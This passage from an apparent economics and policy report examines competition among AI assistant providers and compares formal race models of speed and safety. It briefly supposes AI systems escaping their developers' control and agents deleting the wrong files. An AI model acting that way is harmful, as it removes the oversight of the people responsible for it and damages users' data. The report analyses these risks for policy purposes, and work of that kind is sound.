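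Goldstein and Salib also argue that the cost of training is small relative to the market it opens up, and S/F is the right ratio to use. They cite expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. If that revenue were the entire market and F were $1 billion, there would be room for three firms, and the actual market was larger. The result depends heavily on what F includes. If research and failed experiments brought the annual fixed cost to $5 billion, the same calculation would leave room for only one firm.

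### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The OECD estimates that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. It found sharp declines in every segment, including coding and agents. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. Customers can still spend more overall as they hand more work to agents.

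Spending, by contrast, is rising. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD's June 2026 brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, 65% more. Only part of this belongs in F. Spending on data centres used to answer questions grows with the number of users, and the owners can rent out spare capacity, whereas money spent on training a model that is soon obsolete cannot be recovered.

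Demand was also growing quickly. A March 2026 report cited by Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $25 billion, nearly twice the figure expected for 2025. That growth does not suggest that fixed costs are growing faster than the market. But the investment is many times OpenAI's revenue, and although much of it serves other businesses, investors are spending in anticipation of demand that does not exist yet.

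Only a few firms compete to build the best model. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The OECD's frontier includes eight developers, but a developer can qualify by having the best cheap model, so not all eight are close to the highest capability. If these four firms were the whole market, its HHI would be at least 2,500.

These findings fit Vipra and Korinek's 2023 prediction of concentration at the frontier and competition behind it. Goldstein and Salib describe much the same market in 2026, but they disagree with Vipra and Korinek about how much the followers limit what the leaders can do. The size of that limit depends on how much customers will pay to be six months ahead. A bank that uses an assistant to summarise documents can wait for the followers to catch up, but a company defending its network from attackers who have the newest model needs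 that model too.

This evidence doesn't rule out monopoly, but it makes a lasting monopoly over ordinary assistants unlikely while followers remain this close to the leader. This complicates safety enforcement, because an inspector might have only four companies to visit when a dangerous capability first appears, but about six months later anyone might be able to download a model that has it.

### Where fast following fails

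Fast following depends on followers improving about as quickly as the leader. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop that could widen the leader's advantage. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. Its advantage grows as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. A model that could improve itself without human help might leave every competitor behind.

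The gap could widen quickly. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and AI-assisted research then doubles the leader's speed but not the follower's. A year later, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate, and the follower needs another 18 months to reach the same point, three times the original lag. The lag would grow more slowly if the leader sold access to its best models, because the follower could use them in its own research. The OECD warns that developers may instead give selected partners access to their most capable models, which would favour large established firms. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would slow this feedback loop if all the leaders observed it.

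Followers also need computing power. Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes, so data from users matters much less. But this training requires building practice environments and paying for many attempts. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that replacing collected data with simulated data makes computing power a higher barrier. Goldstein and Salib leave chips, cloud computing and vertical integration out of their analysis, but even a company that downloads a free model needs chips to run it.

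A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the model itself, however little it cost to train. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta could afford to publish Llama because it earns its money from advertising. The supply of free models therefore depends partly on companies with other reasons to fund them, and it could shrink if those reasons changed.

Safety rules could also hold followers back. A standard might forbid developers from publishing the weights of very capable models, or require them to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Either rule could keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but would also make catching up more expensive. In an illustrative market behind the frontier, with spending of $10 billion a year and a fixed cost of $100 million, the formula gives room for ten firms. If restrictions on copying raised the fixed cost to $400 million, there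 would be room for only five. Korinek and Vipra find the same conflict in competition policy. They suggest open-source development and compulsory disclosure of model designs as ways to prevent monopoly, but warn that both carry safety risks.

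## Testing for network effects and lock-in

Even if costs leave room for several providers, users may gather around one. A market tips when one firm's lead reinforces itself until that firm dominates, as happened in search, social networks and app stores. *Contested Ground* links the tipping of digital markets in the 2000s to network effects, zero prices and data feedback loops, in which more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Zero prices matter because a small rival cannot undercut a free service.

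*Contested Ground* argues that rivals in generative AI can still compete on price, since every answer takes computing power and the better models cost more. This applies more to businesses than to consumers. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants and found that only 32% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan. A rival cannot win over the rest by charging less. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited respondents from an online panel in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the ages and education of American AI users.

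### Direct network effects

Messaging apps and social networks have direct network effects, because people join them to reach each other. Suppose that two messaging apps, A and B, are equally good, and that either is worth *a* dollars a month more when everyone uses it than when nobody does. Tastes also differ. The person who most prefers B would pay *t* dollars a month to use it instead of A, the person who most prefers A feels just as strongly the other way, and everyone else is spread evenly between them. If A has a share *x* of the users, the person on the borderline between the two apps gains

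(a − t)(2x − 1)

by choosing A. With *a* at $10, *t* at $4 and A's share at 60%, that gain is $1.20, so the borderline user joins A, and A's lead keeps growing until it has everyone. If *a* is only $1, the same user loses 60 cents by choosing A, and the shares drift back towards half each. The market tips when the network effect is stronger than the differences in taste.

For today's assistants, *a* is close to zero. *Contested Ground* points out that most generative AI tools serve users individually rather than connecting them with one another. Differences in taste are large by comparison, at least between tasks. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but had a 33% share of coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%.

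### Developers and plug-ins

App stores tipped through an indirect network effect. A phone with more users attracts more developers, and their apps attract more users. Suppose 100 extra users bring in enough new apps to attract another 30 users, who bring in enough to attract 9 more, and so on. The total gain is about 143 users, which helps the leader but does not tip the market. The market would tip if each round of new users were at least as large as the one before. Each round is smaller when developers can serve several platforms cheaply, because apps written for the leader then reach its rivals' users too.

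*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj) compares developers who build on AI models with those who build for smartphones. OpenAI reported more than 2 million developers using its API by November 2023. But a developer who calls a model through an API buys answers, not access to ChatGPT's users, and can buy them elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers one standard interface to hundreds of models and can send a request to a fallback model if the preferred one is unavailable.

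Plug-ins that run inside an assistant are more like phone apps, because their makers need the assistant's users. A large assistant could attract plug-ins that its rivals lack, and those plug-ins could attract more users, as apps do in an app store. Studies of API demand do not measure this effect, so they cannot show whether it is developing inside assistants.

### Data feedback loops

Whether a data feedback loop can tip a market depends on who benefits from the data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes across-user learning, which improves a product for everyone, from within-user learning, which improves it only for the person who supplied the data. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's movements improve the traffic predictions for all drivers. A Nest thermostat is an example of within-user learning, because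 it learns one household's preferred temperatures.

In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. With across-user learning, firm *i*'s product is worth

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

to each customer. Here sᵢ is the product's value before any learning, Nᵢ is the number of past periods in which the firm served the market, and fᵢ is the value added by what it learned. This added value never falls as data accumulates, but in the basic version it eventually stops rising, because more data no longer helps. Whichever firm wins one period also wins all later ones.

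The firm that starts with more data does not always win. Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can and its assistant is worth $14 a month to each user. An entrant's assistant is worth $11 now but would be worth $16 with enough data. The entrant has to charge at least $3 less than the incumbent at first, and can charge up to $2 more later. If it learns quickly and can fund the early losses, it takes the market. Across-user learning therefore protects a leader only while its data keeps improving the product and rivals cannot find a substitute for that data or afford to catch up.

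Memory and personalisation make an assistant harder to leave the more a person uses it, but they don't create a network effect. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and writing style becomes more useful to that user but not to anyone else, so this within-user learning locks in existing users without attracting new ones.

Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins under either kind of learning, but earns less when the learning is within users. Each customer would gain later from having a stronger rival to turn to, so the winner has to offer a better price today. Few users of free chatbots think that far ahead, so memory may be more profitable for providers than the model implies.

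A product that learns both about each user and from its users collectively can have a network effect. Users who expect to become attached to a product want the one that others will choose, because it will improve faster. Hagiu and Wright think that Google probably benefits from this in search, even though anyone can try Bing for free. An assistant that remembers its users and also trains on their conversations could benefit in the same way. Still, in their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that data network effects are usually weaker than standard ones and less likely to lock customers in.

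Assistants seem to learn less from each user than search engines do. A click on a search result is a simple signal of what the person wanted, whereas a long conversation is much harder to use for automatic improvement. *Contested Ground* adds that training on text from earlier models can make new models worse, because errors build up over successive generations. The feedback loop from users to better models would be weaker still if Goldstein and Salib are right that reinforcement learning has made user data less important.

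The market's history also suggests that the loop is weak. ChatGPT had about three-quarters of web visits to the leading assistants in February 2025, which should have given OpenAI far more conversations to learn from than any rival had, but Gemini and Claude still gained on it. Claude's gains are better evidence than Gemini's, because Anthropic had no search engine or social network, while Google could draw on decades of data from its other products.

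*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) warns against judging data power by the amount of data a firm already holds. It uses Google's search monopoly as a case study to argue that power increasingly comes from shaping who generates and can use future data. On that view, a browser or an email service could matter more to an AI assistant provider than the provider's archive of past conversations.

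### Memory and other switching costs

A user will switch only if the new product is better by enough to outweigh the switching cost. For example, a user who values a rival assistant at $5 a month more and plans to keep it for a year gains by switching if the time and trouble cost less than $60. High switching costs tend to preserve existing market shares. They tip a market only if one firm already has most of the customers and few new customers are arriving.

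For consumers, switching costs come mainly from conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files. Zou asked people why they stay with their main assistant and had them rate the reasons out of five. People who mainly use Gemini reported the lowest switching costs, at 2.9. They were also the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks (38%, compared with 51% of people who mainly use Claude). They tend to stay with one assistant without feeling tied to it, which looks more like the effect of a convenient default than of lock-in. But people may underestimate how much they would miss an assistant's memory until they lose it.

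Businesses have more to move when they switch providers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes companies that have configured coding agents such as Claude Code, given them permissions and built them into the automated systems that test and release software. It cites an estimate that shifting use towards open-weight models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy, and treats customers' failure to shift as evidence that they value reliability, integration and not having to switch.

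Some of that $25 billion probably reflects differences in quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet the open models' share of use on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss differences in capability, or that customers may care about privacy, brand and support. But companies do switch when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

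### How much customers use several models

Fradkin's study followed daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and looked closely at three releases. Adoption of each new model levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of rivals' models showed no obvious change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any visible fall in the use of comparable models, which Fradkin interprets as growth in the whole market. Other events in the same weeks could have hidden some switching.

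Four popular apps in the study, two for coding and two for chat and role-play, each used a mix of models. This is weaker evidence of multi-homing than it appears, because an app would also show a mix if half of its users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini.

Demirer and colleagues extended the study to December 2025 and added data from companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of these companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those using several models used one of them for over 90% of their work, which suggests they were mainly experimenting. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a company with two models could still depend on a single developer.

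The leaders on OpenRouter changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in 2025, and none of December's ten most popular models had existed in February. Individual uses were more concentrated than the marketplace as a whole. Translation had an HHI of nearly 8,000, and programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000. One firm can therefore dominate a particular task even if none dominates the whole market. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than other businesses do.

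Among consumers, Zou found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. The larger figure may matter more to an official who might suspend an assistant. In *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, Valet (2026) used records of device activity in the United States and Spain to study the six-hour outage that took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline on 4 October 2021. People who already used alternatives moved to them at about ten times the rate of those who did not. Some of the heaviest users of Meta's services were still spending a smaller share of their time on them four weeks later. Leaving an assistant should be easier than leaving a social network, because the user's friends do not have to move too.

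### Default placement and bundling

People often use whichever assistant is already on the screen. Suppose a share *d* of users keep the default assistant regardless of its quality, and it wins a share *m* of the rest. Its market share is then *d* + (1 − *d*)*m*. If *m* is 30%, the default assistant's market share is 44% when *d* is 20% and 86% when *d* is 80%. A default can tip a market when most users keep it and rivals cannot get an equally good placement.

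OpenAI's main competitors own many of the best placements for an assistant. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists Gemini in Google Search, Chrome and Android; Copilot in Windows and GitHub; Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger; and Grok in X. When an assistant is bundled with a product people already use, its owner doesn't have to persuade them to install it.

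Zou's survey suggests that placement is much better at getting people to use an assistant than at making it their main one. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

| Assistant | Used in the past month (%) | Main assistant (%) | Users who make it their main assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 58.2 | 68 |
| Gemini | 77.4 | 25.4 | 33 |
| Copilot | 35.0 | 4.1 | 12 |
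| Claude | 34.1 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Meta AI | 20.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Grok | 19.9 | 1.8 | 9 |

A fifth of AI users had used Meta AI in the past month, but fewer than 1% relied on it most. The survey may undercount its use, because someone who gets an AI answer while searching Instagram may not think of that as using an assistant. About as many people used Claude as Copilot, although Claude wasn't built into an operating system, and more of Claude's users made it their main assistant.

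Bundling may have more effect at work, where the employer chooses the assistant. Employers or schools provided 72% of Copilot's paid plans, compared with 21% of ChatGPT's. An employee who dislikes Copilot may have no approved alternative.

Under Apple's arrangement with Google, Google supplies the models and Apple controls the placement, so iPhone users see Siri. EMARKETER expected the new Siri to work inside the camera, messaging and calendar apps. If Apple stores what Siri learns about its users, that information locks them in to Apple, which could later replace Google's model without asking them to move.

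In August 2024 US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through exclusive deals that made it the default on phones and browsers. His remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 also covered generative AI, to stop Google from using the same methods there. It barred exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for Search, Chrome and Google Assistant. Google also could not require phone makers to install Gemini to get access to the Play Store, or prevent its partners from distributing a rival AI product as well.

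Mehta let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, partly because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been for decades. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. The contract rules protect a rival that wants space on a Samsung phone, for example, but they do not stop Google from building Gemini into Gmail or its other products.

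### Why ChatGPT lost share

ChatGPT's share may be falling because lock-in is weak and people move freely to whichever assistant suits them. Or it may be falling because the owners of older platforms are using their existing power to promote their own assistants, as EMARKETER suggests. In the second case, the decline would be a poor sign for competition, because the market could later tip towards one of those owners.

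Gemini's rise and some survey results fit the platform explanation. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites YouGov data in which the share of US users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while Gemini gained 6.8 points and Copilot 3. Claude's rise is harder to explain this way. In Momentic's figures for the year to October 2026, Claude's share of web visits rose by 9.4 points, nearly as much as Gemini's 10.7, although Anthropic owns no phone system, browser or social network. Gemini also lost share after April, while Claude kept growing.

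These figures are weaker evidence about lock-in than they seem, because a leader can lose share without losing users. ChatGPT's visits barely fell, so much of its loss of share came from its rivals' growth. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had all been growing, and warns that they may not coexist as easily once market growth slows. ChatGPT's existing users could be firmly attached to it even as new users and new kinds of work go to its rivals.

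Distribution helps explain why so many people use Gemini, but Claude's growth and the tiny share of people who use Meta AI as their main assistant suggest that it does not yet decide which assistant people rely on. The best evidence against strong lock-in comes from surveys rather than market shares. The surveys show that many people have tried a second assistant. A clearer test will come when most potential users already have an assistant and providers have to win customers from one another.

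### What agents could change

Social networks are the least useful comparison for today's assistants, since people gain little from using the same assistant as their friends. Search engines are partly comparable, because assistants also learn from their users, though apparently less effectively. The closest comparison is with operating systems and office software, where defaults, bundling and stored files keep customers from switching.

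Agents that hold a user's accounts, files and permissions would strengthen that parallel. A user who leaves a chatbot may lose some useful history, but a user who leaves an agent that pays bills, answers email and manages a calendar has to grant all those permissions again and check that nothing has been missed. Using two agents at once would also be harder than using two chatbots, because both agents might reply to the same email or book the same appointment.

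Trust could become another barrier. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Some of that gap must arise because people choose assistants they already trust. But if trust comes largely from use, a new provider would find it harder to persuade people to give it access to their bank accounts, because they have no experience of its product.

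Agents could also bring back network effects. A shop or airline might adapt its booking system to the most popular agent first, which would make that agent more useful and attract more users. *Contested Ground* similarly suggests that companies could build generative AI into platforms that connect different groups of users and collect large amounts of their data. Agents that negotiated or shared work with one another might have direct network effects if they worked best with agents from the same provider.

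The same technology could make switching providers easier. A new agent could copy a user's files, reconnect their accounts and set up their old routines, which many people would otherwise put off for months. But the old provider would have to give the new agent access and hand over what it had learned about the user, and a provider that is losing customers has little reason to do either unless the law requires it.

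## How the number of rivals changes the incentive to be safe

Several providers will probably keep competing for some time, so a safety standard has to work while they compete. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how competition affects safety. Most of these models describe a race in which each firm divides its effort between speed and safety, the first to finish gains the most, and people outside the firm bear part of the harm from any disaster it causes.

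Suppose that a month of extra testing would cut the expected harm from a new model by $100 million, of which the developer would bear $20 million. The developer runs the tests if a month's delay costs it $10 million in sales. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay might cost $50 million. The developer then skips the tests, even though they would have reduced expected harm by twice the cost of the delay.

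An additional rival may increase what each developer loses by delaying, or reduce the share of the harm that each developer bears. It may also make each developer's chance of winning so small that cutting corners is hardly worthwhile. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

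### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

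Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is ε/*n*, because a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and each team wins with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

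s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of a disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Additional teams don't increase what a team gains by cutting a corner, but they make it less likely that the team will have to live with the result.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. If they all know each other's capability, adding teams again raises the risk, because the gap between the top two teams tends to be smaller in a larger field, and the leader takes fewer precautions when the second-placed team is close behind.

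If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race more dangerous or safer, depending on how much capability matters relative to precautions. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of a disaster from 56% to 72%. With μ at 5, capability matters much more than precautions, and the same change lowers the probability from 3.0% to 1.3%. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

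In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and any lead, however small, is enough to win the race. Most later models drop one or both assumptions.

### A fixed pool of resources

Safety work takes chips and staff as well as time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the risk that it will end in catastrophe.

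In the main comparison, the industry's total resources stay the same however many firms share them, but a larger share goes to speed when there are more firms. Suppose that an industry has 100 units of computing power. Two firms with 50 units each might spend 40% on speed, which leaves 60 units for safety across the industry. Five firms with 20 units each might spend 70% on speed, which leaves 30. These percentages are invented, but they show the direction of the result. With more firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

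Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but with more, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of its authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

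For example, suppose a firm that stays out of the race faces a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100, an expected loss of 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32%, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize worth 40 if no catastrophe occurs. Counting the prize, its expected loss is about 25, so it joins even though it would prefer that no firm raced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with the mathematics that investors use to decide when to commit money to a project. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. Unlike in nuclear deterrence theory, the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe does not make firms in this model hold back, but well-designed private liability can. A firm can avoid liability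 by not deploying an unsafe system, but it can't avoid a catastrophe that a rival causes.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the critical size. When there are fewer firms, extra computing power can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of it on safety. Rationing chips in such a market could therefore increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough support to pursue safety as well as new capabilities.

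Bueno de Mesquita also thinks the model explains why some AI companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. If that is right, Amodei's call for legislation could serve Anthropic's interests without being the regulatory capture that Sacks alleges.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how hard developers race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, and a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them.

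Gan works out how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Gan calls this amount the hurdle and measures it as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With N identical developers, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much a developer prefers income now to income later. Π is the prize for becoming the commercial leader. B is the value each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

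The formula comes from comparing a developer's gain from arriving one month earlier with its share of the added hazard. The developer gains r from not having to wait, and its better odds of winning the prize are worth κ × (N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB), where the last fraction is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so each developer's own models account for one Nth of it. Setting the gain equal to one Nth of the added hazard and multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

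The second term, the contest part, grows with the number of developers. If the prize is worth three times what each developer keeps anyway (Π = 3B), the term is κ × 1 × 3/5, or 0.6κ, for two developers and κ × 2 × 3/6, or 1.0κ, for three. The table also includes Gan's estimates of the consequences.

| Developers | Contest part | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
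|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.6κ | 5.0 | 11 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.0κ | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| 5 | 1.5κ | 12.5 | 95 | 81 |

A single developer has the same hurdle as an industry under a rule that sets one pace for everyone. The takeoff period would last 69 months in both cases, compared with 18 months when three developers race. The rule would allow developers to use only 0.06% of their computing power on capability, which is close to stopping altogether and much stricter than anything likely to be adopted. The best rule that delays the end of the period by at most a year would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

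These figures describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability, then set κ, the strength of the contest, to produce that result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

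One developer achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its spending on capability to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if the rule bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model rivals slow down in response to a believable commitment. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize, Π, and the number of developers, N. Rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. If the prize is three times B, a small slowdown by one developer would make a single rival slow down but three rivals speed up.

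More safety work can also lead to faster racing. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they would use all the rest for capability, and the probability of catastrophe would be 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it calls for audits but leaves each company free to choose its pace.

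Publishing research has the opposite effect in the model. If every developer immediately published its findings on capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan warns that real releases come late and omit private work, and that foreign rivals can use them too. An open-weight model released six months after the closed model it matches does little to reduce competition.

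### How adding rivals can weaken the race

Gan's main result depends on the assumption that a new developer adds no danger to the industry at a given speed, and only divides the existing danger into smaller portions. Gan also tries a version in which each developer brings a fixed amount of hazard of its own, equal to a third of the total for three developers. The contest part of the hurdle becomes

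3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

With Π = 3B, this is 0.9κ for two developers, 1.0κ for three, 0.96κ for four and 0.9κ for five. It peaks at three because each developer now bears the same fraction of its own hazard however many rivals it has, while its chance of winning the prize keeps falling. In Gan's calculations, the total danger still increases with each added developer, up to five. A merger that reduced the field from five to three would make the remaining developers slightly keener to race but would lower the total danger.

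Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches almost the same result from different assumptions. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The danger depends only on the most reckless player's choice, so a more careful player loses power without making the world safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless.

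Polborn concludes that competition is most dangerous with two rivals and that each additional rival reduces recklessness. With many rivals, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. A single developer would be safer still because it has no rivals.

Polborn's condition for an equilibrium contains the same expression as Gan's alternative version, but with R, the value of the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe, in place of Π/B. The expression is largest at 1 + √(1 + R) players, so the worst number is two when R is close to zero, three when R is 3, and four when R is 8. Polborn's result for two rivals therefore applies when the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. Developers who expect AGI to bring enormous wealth may put R higher, which would make the worst number larger.

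The calculation also assumes that a new player is like the others. In Polborn's model, the player who values winning most determines how reckless everyone is. A sixth developer that cared more about winning than the first five could therefore make all of them less careful, even though the calculation implies that adding a similar developer would make them more careful.

### Releasing too early or too late

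Race models usually treat delay as good for safety, but society also loses when a useful and safe product arrives late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or later. Either system may be unsafe. Deploying a system reveals whether it is, and the firm can then withdraw it. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a limited trial that gives some information about safety. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

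Choi and colleagues compare what the two firms do with what would maximise their joint profit. When the probability that the system is unsafe is fairly low, both firms may deploy too early because each wants the larger share. At a higher probability, too few may deploy because each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe. At a still higher probability, neither deploys early, and competition makes no difference.

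The more similar the two technologies are, the more likely the firms are to race. A head start takes customers from a rival only if the rival is still in the market later. Similar technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together, so a firm that stays in the market will probably still have a rival. This is a realistic concern for AI assistants, since many use the same few models or training methods. But when technologies are similar, each firm can also learn more from its rival's release, which gives it a reason to wait if its own tests are poor.

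Sometimes each firm would wait if the other did, but both deploy early because each expects the other to deploy early. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing out. Believable promises to wait would then be enough to prevent the race, if competition law allowed the firms to exchange them.

They also work out how much of the harm a firm should pay for. A monopolist's incentives match society's when the ratio of the harm others bear to the firm's liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If consumers gain $20 for every $10 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some products whose benefits outweighed their risks. With two firms, the right level of liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still try to get ahead of the other.

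Companies can deploy too little, which is a reason not to judge a safety standard only by how many releases it stops. This reasoning applies best to products like a medical chatbot, which a company can switch off when it gives bad advice. Withdrawing a system helps much less if people have already used it to design a weapon, or if it has escaped its developer's control.

### Customers who pay for safety

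Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models business customers who pay for safer AI. One provider serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business decides how much safety training to add, and then how much to sell. In the basic version, only the businesses pay for accidents, such as the chatbot giving a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

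Competition generally leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, and a business with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. Suppose two businesses each have costs of 0.4 per sale, on a scale where 1 is the most a customer would pay, and one cuts its costs to 0.3. By Tsoy's formula for profits, the other business's loss equals 22% of the first one's gain if their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and 36% if they are close substitutes (0.9). That part of the gain adds nothing to the industry's profit, but it still gives each business a reason to invest in safety.

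The provider may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates don't capture all the value this spending creates for its business customers. Its training benefits every customer, so the shortfall could matter more than any single business's spending. A legal minimum for safety would raise investment in the model, but a strict one would reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

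Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for frontier developers. It argues that fierce competition should lead them to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and hard to sell. Customers have little way, however, to reward a company for preventing something that has never happened, and the paper finds that frontier companies neglect research on unlikely catastrophes. It also points to a growing number of reports that these companies rush their tests for dangerous capabilities.

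### When firms can watch each other

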